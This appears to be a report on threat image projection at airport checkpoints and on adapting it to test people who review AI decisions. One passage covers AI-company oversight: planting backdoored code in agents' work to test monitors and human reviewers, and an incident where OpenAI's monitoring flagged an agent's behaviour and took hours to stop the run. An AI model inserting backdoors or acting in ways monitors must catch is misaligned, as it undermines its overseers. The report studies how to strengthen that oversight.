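At a real checkpoint, almost all of the machine's alarms are false. If one bag in a million contained a bomb, and the machine raised an alarm on 75 per cent of bombs and 9 per cent of harmless bags, there would be about 120,000 false alarms for every true one, and no screener could learn from experience that an alarm is worth believing.

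TIP can raise the share of alarms that are true, if its test images carry alarms. If test bombs appeared in 2 per cent of 10,000 bags, and three-quarters of those bombs carried alarms, the screener would see 150 true alarms and about 880 false ones, so roughly one alarm in seven would be true. That is still well below the level at which screeners in the experiment ignored half of the true alarms on difficult targets, but it is much higher than the one in 120,000 without TIP.

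### Right, wrong and missing alarms

The same team measured all the possible combinations in a second experiment. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, analysed the decisions of 98 screeners, about half of whom had less than a year's experience. Each had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 384 images. Sixteen images showed a bomb hidden in a laptop or other electrical device, and 32 showed a gun or knife hidden the same way. One of the three groups worked without alarms. The other two had a machine that marked 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images, and the researchers told them its hit rate and false alarm rate beforehand. One of these groups saw the devices in separate trays, and the other saw them inside packed bags, as at airports where passengers no longer have to take out their laptops.

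| Image | Reported when the device was in a tray | Reported when the device was in a bag |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, with an alarm | 58% | 46% |
| Bomb, no alarm | 40% | 18% |
| Harmless, with an alarm | 13% | 8% |
| Harmless, no alarm | 9% | 3% |

Screeners were good at dismissing the machine's false alarms, but they also cleared about half of the images in which it had correctly flagged a bomb. When the machine missed a bomb, screeners missed it too 60 per cent of the time with trays and 82 per cent of the time with bags.

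The system hit rate now has a second part, because these screeners could also find bombs without an alarm:

trays: 0.75 × 58 + 0.25 × 40 = about 54 per cent

bags: 0.75 × 46 + 0.25 × 18 = 39 per cent

The machine alone marked 75 per cent of the bombs. If staff had searched every bag with an alarm, they would have found far more bombs than the screeners did by judging the alarms on the screen, but they would also have had to search more bags. Out of 1,000 harmless bags, the machine would mark about 90, and the screeners would send only 7 to 12 of those to be searched. Huegli and colleagues consider the extra searches worthwhile, and recommend that every bag with an alarm go to a second check, such as a hand search or a swab for traces of explosives.

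Screeners with alarms found more bombs in trays than screeners without alarms, so the alarms were useful even though screeners often ignored them. The alarms had no effect on how well screeners found guns and knives, which the machine could not detect. This eases the worry that a marked area draws attention away from the rest of the bag.

The evidence on missed alarms is limited because the machine failed to mark only four bombs in each condition, so the figures of 60 and 82 per cent depend heavily on how hard those four were to see. Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses to too much reliance on the machine, but screeners would have missed some of those bombs without it. The bombs were also unusually difficult to recognise because the electronic devices hid their wires and detonators, so screeners might recognise more of them at an ordinary checkpoint. Screeners might also be more inclined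 to ignore alarms there, since a smaller share would be true than in the experiment, where 26 per cent of the alarms for explosives were.

Among the 59 screeners who completed a questionnaire, those who rated the machine as more trustworthy were not significantly more likely to follow its alarms, or to clear a bag when it gave no alarm. An airport that wants to know whether its screeners trust a machine too much or too little therefore has to observe their decisions.

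### The alarm on a test image

TIP can record those decisions, but its designers have to choose whether a test bomb appears with an alarm. If it never does, screeners learn that every alarm is false and that bombs appear without one. If it always does, they learn that an image without an alarm is safe. A sensible design shows alarms on test bombs about as often as the machine would raise them on real ones.

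Even then, a single hit rate would combine two skills: judging alarms and finding bombs without them. With the machine from the experiment, a screener who confirms every true alarm but finds nothing without one would score 75 per cent, the same as a screener who ignores the alarms and recognises three-quarters of the bombs unaided. The first needs practice in searching images, while the second might only need to be told to take alarms seriously.

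The remedy is to record, with each result, whether the machine had raised an alarm. Cormier and Fobes planned to do this in 1996, along with the type of alarm and the time the operator took. The published European rules for TIP require the system to store each screener's responses but do not mention alarms.

### Software that clears bags without a screener

Software can also determine which images a screener sees. The original EU regulation of 2015 allowed "auto clear software", which could pass simple images without threats and send the rest to a screener. Point 12.13.1.6 prohibited the software from clearing test images. Without that rule, it might have removed the easiest tests before anyone saw them, and the screener's score would have depended partly on the software.

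But the rule also meant that TIP could not reveal the software's mistakes, because every test image went to the screener whatever the software would have done with it. Suppose the software wrongly clears 10 per cent of bags with bombs, and the screener finds 85 per cent of the bombs in the images that remain. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the checkpoint stops 0.9 × 85, or about 77 per cent of bombs. If an update causes the software to wrongly clear 30 per cent, the checkpoint stops only about 60 per cent, but the TIP score stays at 85 per cent.

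An airport could measure both by running the software on each test image in the background, recording the result, and showing the image to the screener whatever the result. It could also test the software separately, which is much easier than testing a person because software does not get bored or perform better when it is being tested. A laboratory can therefore run thousands of images through it. Those images would have to resemble what passengers currently carry, and projected threats could mislead software as well as people if merging them into the bag images leaves flaws.

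Automatic clearance also changes the test for the screener. If 200 of 10,000 bags have a test and the software clears half of the others, the screener sees 5,100 images, and the share with a test rises from 2 to almost 4 per cent. A nearly empty bag also becomes suspicious, because the screener would know that the software normally clears such bags and that this one is probably there because of a test or a possible threat. That is a fair clue about real bags too, but it makes the easiest tests even easier.

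The ban on clearing test images disappeared from the published law on 1 April 2023, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) replaced the whole chapter on auto clear software. The new chapter covers automated prohibited items detection (APID) software, which raises an alarm for prohibited items in general. It does not mention TIP, and the 2026 amendment did not change it. A similar ban may exist in the unpublished decision that contains the detailed standards.

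### TIP on current scanners

The 2023 regulation changed who makes decisions at cabin baggage checkpoints. If an airport uses EDS equipment, either a screener or APID software must examine each image, so a person no longer has to look at every bag. An explosives alarm must also lead to screening by a second method. Screeners may dismiss the alarm on screen only if they can identify the object and the equipment dates from before 1 July 2023 and works without APID software.

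The second change is in line with Huegli and colleagues' recommendation. Screeners can no longer dismiss an explosives alarm on the screen, a decision that CTX operators often got wrong, so TIP can no longer test how well they make it. The person who carries out the second check can still make a mistake, but TIP does not cover hand searches.

Alarms from APID software still need a person's judgement, because the regulation requires staff to resolve them "to the satisfaction of the screener". If an airport shows screeners only the images with an alarm, they are in the same position as the CTX operators of 1996. They can overrule the software when it flags a harmless bag, but they never see a bag in which it misses a gun. TIP could then test how screeners respond to alarms, but it would provide no evidence about the bags the software clears.

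Such software is now reaching the approval stage. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) runs a common process in which national laboratories test security equipment. Its public list of 28 July 2026 (ECAC, 2026) includes SeeTrue's detection software for CT scanners from Analogic and Rapiscan, and Smiths Detection's software for its own CT scanner. The SeeTrue entry dates from January 2026 and the Smiths Detection entry from ECAC's 10 April edition. Both are at standard 1, one of three standards whose contents the EU keeps secret. A report on commercial systems by CASRA (2023) also has a restricted version, which only regulators and members of the research project may read. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how many threats the software misses or how many false alarms its reviewers must handle.

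Point 12.5 applies to EDS equipment as well as conventional X-ray machines, so an airport that uses TIP on a CT scanner with explosives detection must meet the same conditions. The public rules do not specify whether the detection software analyses a bag before or after TIP adds a threat, or whether a test image must carry an alarm.

Remote screening allows better tests because screeners can receive test images of whole bags, including harmless bags with false alarms. An airport could then repeat the check from the 1996 plan for cabin baggage to find out whether screeners treat test images differently from real bags.

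Most of the evidence for TIP scores comes from older equipment. Buser and colleagues' study used machines without automatic detection, so its results do not show how reliable a score is when screeners have alarms to help them. CT also lets screeners see objects without the overlapping clutter of an ordinary X-ray image. If this makes most test images easy, each score will need many more tests.

Scores from one generation of a technology may not apply to the next either. The European Commission's 2026 amendment requires EDS equipment installed from 1 September 2027 to meet a newer detection standard than equipment installed earlier. A machine that detects smaller quantities of explosives, for example, might raise alarms on different bags, and an airport would have to collect new results before it could judge how well its screeners review those alarms.

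## Applying the method to people who review AI decisions

A benefits officer who approves or overrides an AI system's recommendations does much the same job as a screener who judges a machine's alarms. The employer can count how many cases each officer closes in a day, but not how many bad recommendations the officer would catch.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI companies test their oversight the way airports test baggage screeners. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in the work of the AI agents that now do much of the companies' research, then count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The paper cites as precedents the images of weapons that the TSA projects onto screeners'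 displays and the samples with known results that clinical laboratories must process alongside patients' samples.

Apollo has already planted failures in agents' transcripts to test the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. But Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

A single detection rate for the whole chain would be a poor measure of the human reviewers. If 30 of 100 planted flaws escape, the monitors may have failed to flag them, or the reviewers may have dismissed correct flags, and each fault needs a different remedy. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, further software filters them, and people read about 50. Few flaws planted at random would reach the reviewers, so someone would have to put flawed transcripts among those 50 to test them.

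The same method could work in offices where people review AI recommendations on benefits, loans, medical diagnoses or social media posts.

### TIP, part by part

| Part of TIP | At the X-ray screen | For a reviewer of AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Library | Pictures of guns, knives and bombs | Cases in which experts know that the AI recommendation is wrong, mixed with cases in which it is right |
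| Insertion | A test image appears during ordinary work | A test case arrives in the ordinary queue |
| Record | A hit or miss under the screener's login | An approval or override under the reviewer's login |
| Feedback | A message right after the decision | A message right after the decision, with the error marked |
| Removal | The fictional item disappears | The software cancels the decision before anyone acts on it |
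| Control of the settings | An administrator, with a national authority checking | An outside body that approves the cases and sets the insertion rate |

A test can use a real case or an invented one, much as an airport can use FTIs or CTIs. With a real case, the software replaces the AI's recommendation with a wrong one. But nobody has yet established the right decision, so the "wrong" recommendation may turn out to be correct. With an invented case, experts prepare the whole file and agree on the answer beforehand. Many reviewers never meet the applicants, so invented cases suit them, just as CTIs suit screeners who work out of sight of the passengers.

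*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) contains a question that would make a good test case. A client of the US food stamp programme wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. California allows this for seniors but not for younger adults without a disability. A library could include a version of the file for each type of client, both with an AI recommendation to refuse the deduction. The recommendation would be wrong only for the senior, so a reviewer who gave the same answer both times would probably not have read the file closely.

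The cases with sound recommendations are essential, because they expose a reviewer who overrides everything, much as the Italian guards reported almost every tray.

The software should have the same small chance of adding a test after every case. Along with each hit or miss, it should record the kind of error, the version of the AI system, the time taken, and whether the reviewer opened the document that contradicted the recommendation, such as a payslip. A reviewer who never opened the document needs different help from one who misread it.

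Removing test cases takes more care in office work than in baggage screening. A fictional gun exists only on the monitor, but approving a test recommendation can trigger a letter, a payment or an entry in another database. The organisation may also use reviewers' decisions to retrain the AI system. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit guide from Britain's data protection regulator, warns that reviewers can introduce errors into an AI system's later decisions, and approved test errors could do the same. The software therefore has to stop every test decision from taking effect and keep it out of statistics and training data.

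The feedback message can appear as soon as the reviewer decides. It keeps the reviewer from writing up a fictitious case and, after a miss, points to the evidence. A reviewer who overrides a recommendation in a real case needs no message. Omitting it avoids the misleading reassurance of an airport's "no test" message, though reviewers will still learn that a case is real when no message appears.

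Given the American tampering of 1999, it would be unwise to let the employer or the supplier of the AI system control the settings, since both benefit from good scores. A financial supervisor, health regulator or public auditor could approve the library, set the insertion rate and check the log of changes without running each test itself. It would need more specialist knowledge than an aviation authority, because mistakes vary between AI systems more than the threat from a bomb varies between airports.

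### Professionals with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers have already given professionals false AI advice on purpose. In mid-2025, Gosciak and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help clients apply for food stamps but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions, and 94 of them saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had written the suggestions into the test in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 per cent.

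For 35 of the questions, at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The table gives the share of correct answers to those questions.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The top row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on human review. Of every 100 caseworkers, about 75 could answer an easy question alone, but only 30 answered it correctly after reading a wrong suggestion. At least 45 of the 75 therefore knew enough to reject the suggestion but did not. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because only four of the questions were easy. The figures in the hard row are low because most caseworkers did not know those answers anyway, so they could not oversee an AI system on those questions.

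These are rates of correct answers. The true detection rates may be somewhat higher, because a caseworker could see that the suggestion was wrong and then pick another wrong answer. The results also call for caution because 37 per cent of participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, though Gosciak and colleagues argue that distracted people are a realistic sample of a busy profession.

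The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy correlated at only 0.04 with its real accuracy. They reported following about 70 per cent of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. This affects how to score a reviewer, because someone who rejects half of all recommendations at random will catch half of the planted errors without any skill.

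In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers known as ASHAs followed 84.7 per cent of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7 per cent of its incorrect ones in clear-cut situations. They thus rejected 41.3 per cent of the bad advice and 15.3 per cent of the good:

d′ = z(0.413) − z(0.153) = −0.22 − (−1.02) = 0.8

A d′ of zero would mean reviewers could not tell good advice from bad at all. The screeners in Sterchi and colleagues' experiment scored above 2, though on a very different task.

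Training in how AI systems fail does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. Those doctors named the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent in the group whose recommendations were sound.

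The 76.1 per cent covers all six cases, including the three with sound recommendations. If the doctors did as well on those as the other group, their rate on the three flawed cases was

2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = about 62 per cent

About 30 per cent of the participants never consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If those participants did as well as the other group, the doctors who read the wrong advice were right only about half the time. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap between the groups may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Because some reviewers may never read the recommendation, the software in a workplace test must record whether each one did.

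The participants in these experiments were not doing their ordinary work. The chatbot was wrong on up to 47 per cent of the caseworkers' questions and in half of the doctors' cases, far more often than most employers would tolerate. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so reviewers in a real office with a good AI system could catch an even smaller share of its errors. But reviewers at work can also look up the rule or ask a colleague, which the caseworkers were asked not to do. Only unannounced tests during ordinary work could show which effect is larger.

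### How long a score takes

The main practical obstacle is volume. Take a reviewer who handles 40 cases a day, with tests in 2 per cent of them:

tests per day: 40 × 0.02 = 0.8

working days to reach 100 tests: 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125

At 0.8 tests a day, this reviewer needs about half a year to collect 100 tests. The average screener at the airport Buser and colleagues studied took 345 in the same time, which would take this reviewer 431 working days, or nearly two years. But a team of 20 such reviewers together takes 16 tests a day and reaches 100 in 6.25 working days.

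The caseload makes a large difference. The figures below are illustrations, all with 2 per cent insertion.

| Cases per reviewer per day | Tests per day | Working days to 100 tests, one reviewer | Working days to 100 tests, 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, such as complex loans | 0.2 | 500 | 25 |
| 40, such as benefits claims | 0.8 | 125 | 6.25 |
| 400, such as social media posts | 8 | 12.5 | less than 1 |

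Individual scores are therefore realistic for content moderators but almost useless for people who judge a few difficult cases a day. People at Anthropic read 50 transcripts a week. If 2 per cent were tests, all the readers together would see one test a week, and 100 tests would take almost two years. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest planting flawed proposals among the most serious decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run, to measure how often people override them. If a company's leaders made 20 such decisions a year, even 20 planted proposals would double their work, and the measured override rate would still have a typical error of about 11 percentage points.

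Nor is 100 a magic number. It gave a passable reliability at one airport, and how many tests an office needs depends on how much its reviewers differ. If s is the standard deviation of their true detection rates and p is the average rate, the number of tests for a reliability of 0.7 is roughly

n = (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (p × (1 − p) − s²) ÷ s²

With an average detection rate of 60 per cent, this gives the following.

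| Spread of true rates between reviewers (s) | Tests needed | Working days at 0.8 tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points | 23 | 29 |
| 10 percentage points | 54 | 68 |
| 5 percentage points | 222 | 278 |

No one has published data on how much scores vary among people who review AI decisions at work, so an employer would have to run the tests for some months before knowing whether an individual reviewer's score was informative.

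An employer who wants scores sooner could insert more tests, but each test takes a reviewer far longer than it takes an airport screener. A reviewer who handles 40 cases in an eight-hour day spends 12 minutes on each, so the 345 tests that take a screener less than an hour and a half would take the reviewer 69 hours. If 10 per cent of cases were tests, the reviewer would reach 100 tests in 25 days, but would spend 48 minutes of every day on fictitious applicants, which would delay decisions on real ones.

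For an ordinary benefits office, team scores look like the best starting point. At an average detection rate of 60 per cent, 100 pooled tests have a typical error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough for the office to notice if a new AI system or a heavier workload has cut detection to 40 per cent. The tests have to come from many cases. If 20 reviewers all see the same five, the result mostly reflects how hard those five are. Reviewers could still get feedback on each test, with no consequences for an individual until that person's record is long enough to judge. To check one person sooner, the employer could set the equivalent of a screener's classroom test, with 50 cases in a single sitting.

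Planted errors are also unnecessary where real ones are common. The chatbot whose design inspired Gosciak and colleagues was right on 85 per cent of their multiple-choice questions. An auditor who rechecked 100 decisions based on such a system would find about 15 errors and could count how many the reviewers had caught. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for AI companies, which would record defects found later in AI-generated work and whether a person had reviewed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI, since rubber-stamping can go unnoticed there.

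The cost of this method rises as the AI improves:

cases to recheck for 100 real errors = 100 ÷ error rate

The auditor has to recheck 667 cases at an error rate of 15 per cent, 10,000 at 1 per cent and 100,000 at 0.1 per cent. Planting errors becomes worthwhile as the error rate falls, probably at around 1 per cent for cases that take an expert several minutes.

### When experts disagree about the answer

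Whether an X-ray image contains a gun has a clear right answer, but experts may disagree about whether an applicant is a good credit risk or a joke is hateful. A reviewer could therefore be marked wrong for a correct answer. If the official answer is wrong in 5 per cent of the tests, a perfect reviewer will score only 95 per cent.

Gosciak and colleagues dealt with this by basing their questions on errors that government auditors had found in real cases and having two experts confirm every answer. An employer could likewise discard any case on which the experts disagree, and let reviewers appeal against a miss, which would also reveal bad tests.

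Planting errors works well for rules and facts, such as a deduction that the law allows or a payslip that the AI misread. It leaves out judgement calls, where an AI system may do just as much harm. A good score on planted errors would therefore show only that reviewers catch clear mistakes. To check judgement calls, the employer would need another method, such as having two people decide the same case independently.

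### Keeping the error away from real people

A planted refusal could stop somebody's food money if it took effect, a danger that a projected image of a bomb doesn't pose. If the office's 20 reviewers take 16 tests a day between them, they take 4,000 over 250 working days. If they miss 40 per cent, they approve 1,600 false recommendations, and the software has to stop every one. If it fails once in 1,000 times, one or two get through each year on average.

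Using invented applicants removes most of this danger, because a false refusal that is carried out by mistake then affects nobody. It also avoids delaying a real applicant while the reviewer works through a false recommendation. In medicine, the test could use an old scan, under an invented name, whose diagnosis later events have confirmed. Altering a current hospital patient's record would be very hard to justify, since another doctor might read it before the reviewer's decision triggers the correction.

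The same applies to the backdoored code that Pistillo and colleagues mention. A company could plant it in a copy of the software that no one can release. But reviewers must not be able to recognise the copy, and any difference from the real software could help them do so.

### Files that look real

A realistic test case is harder to fake in a benefits file than in an X-ray image, because the X-ray is a single picture and the file may include bank statements, a landlord's letter, notes of phone calls and links to a tax database. A thorough reviewer who looks up the invented applicant's tax record and finds nothing will realize the case is a test. Careful reviewers would then learn to look for missing records, and they would score well for doing that rather than for judging the AI's decision.

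The difficulty doesn't arise in jobs where the reviewer sees everything on one screen, as with a social media post, a scan or a chatbot's answer. For other jobs, the employer could change the names and dates in closed cases and add matching records to the connected databases, though privacy law may limit the use of old files. AI can do some of the drafting. Gosciak and colleagues generated their questions with GPT-4 before experts checked the answers. A reviewer who takes 0.8 tests a day needs 200 cases a year to avoid repeats. If two experts each spent an hour on every case, building the library would take 400 hours a year, which is reasonable for a large department but not for a small lender.

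The false recommendation also has to be convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, found that they resisted incorrect advice 92 per cent of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35 per cent of the time when a citation seemed to support it. A library of recommendations without citations would therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors if the AI system they supervise usually cites a source for its mistakes.

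Confidence ratings raise the same problem as alarms on test images. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors again received three wrong recommendations out of six. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light showing confidence, based on ratings from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. If an office used such lights, planted errors would have to get a red light about as often as real errors do.

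An employer could check whether reviewers can tell invented files from real ones by repeating the comparison of harmless test images and real bags that Cormier and Fobes planned in 1996. If reviewers override 15 per cent of the sound recommendations in invented files but only 5 per cent of those in comparable real files, the invented files probably look suspicious. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test. The test results would therefore probably overstate how many real errors the reviewers catch.

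### Mistakes that change with the model

Knives look much the same from year to year, but a new version of an AI system may stop making its old mistakes and start making others. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, found that the kind of mistakes a system makes can affect how well people catch them. They took pairs of photographs that four commercial face recognition systems had wrongly matched. All four systems were similarly accurate, failing to match photographs of the same person at most 1 per cent of the time. Each of 801 volunteers judged 12 pairs from one system, nine of which showed different people.

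The volunteers' ability to spot the false matches depended on which system had made them. It also fell at stricter security settings, where the system makes fewer false matches but the remaining ones look more alike. The volunteers had no training and did not see the system's decision, so professionals might do better, or worse if they trusted the system. The result still suggests that a more accurate AI system may leave its reviewers with errors that are harder to spot.

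Consider what this does to an old library, with invented figures for 1,000 cases.

| | Errors by the AI | Caught by reviewers | Errors that get through | Score on the old library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 | 80% |
| New version | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 | 80% |

The new version makes fewer than half as many errors, but just as many reach the public, and this isn't visible in the test scores. The wording of an answer can also affect how well reviewers distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, health workers accepted correct and incorrect answers at nearly the same rate when the advice was framed one way, while another framing produced a gap of 81 percentage points.

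The best remedy is to rebuild part of the library for each version of the model, using errors that auditors have found in that version's output, and to report scores separately by version. Keeping a core of cases unchanged would help to show whether the reviewers or the errors had changed. Separate reporting is another reason to use team scores, because a reviewer with 0.8 tests a day would take fewer than 70 on each version if the supplier replaced the model every four months.

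No library can include a kind of mistake that nobody has noticed yet. Airports have a milder form of this problem with new types of bomb, because they have intelligence about what attackers are building. With a new AI model, the first evidence of an unfamiliar error may be a complaint from someone the error has harmed.

### Reviewers who notice and approve anyway

A screener who sees a suspicious shape can press a button and stop the belt, but a reviewer who wants to reject an AI decision may have to write a justification, ask a supervisor and fall behind on a daily target. The reviewer may therefore notice an error and still approve the decision, and the record would show the same miss as if the reviewer had not noticed it.

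A reviewer who doesn't override a planted error may still have noticed it. This is a serious objection to scoring individuals, but a good reason to test teams, because an applicant suffers equally whether the reviewer misses an error or notices it and lets it stand. To find the cause, the software could offer an "I have doubts" button that takes a second to press and has no consequences for the reviewer. If a team expresses doubts about 80 per cent of the planted errors but overrides only 50 per cent, its main problem is what happens after reviewers notice an error. The button would have to be available on every case, and some reviewers might press it constantly to protect themselves.

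A reviewer may notice a problem long before anyone stops it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the company's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A test that ended when the reviewer spotted the problem would have recorded a quick success, so the planted case should run until someone has taken the action that would prevent the harm.

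The effect of time pressure on reviewers' errors may be less simple than it seems. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 assessments in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI system's advice and could then revise their estimate. In 38 assessments, about 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice. Time pressure did not change that rate, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Because the 560 assessments include some in which the advice was right, the 7 per cent understates how often experts abandoned a correct judgement when the advice was wrong.

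Employers can fix some of this without any test. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding the system must not harm the careers of reviewers whose employer judges them by speed. Planted errors could then show whether such a promise holds. If reviewers catch a smaller share of them on the busiest days, or override the system less often after managers announce a new target, the caseload is the likely cause.

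### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many that assess people for public benefits or credit. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

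The article does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. A provider could supply an override button and a clear warning about over-reliance without knowing whether reviewers ever use the button at the right time. A regulator could still argue that oversight is not effective if reviewers miss most errors, and planting errors would be one way to show that they do.

The requirement is not yet in force. After an amendment in 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as benefits and credit will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Ordinary content moderation is not on the list of high-risk uses. The technical standards meant to specify the duties are late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one for high-risk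 systems, on quality management, so a later standard could still require detection rates.

Britain's regulator, the ICO, comes closer to TIP, but it lists "mystery shopping exercises" only as an option to consider. In these exercises, a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. Read literally, this tests whether reviewers stand by an objection they have already made, which is useful where managers or software push them to give in. It would not show how many errors they fail to notice.
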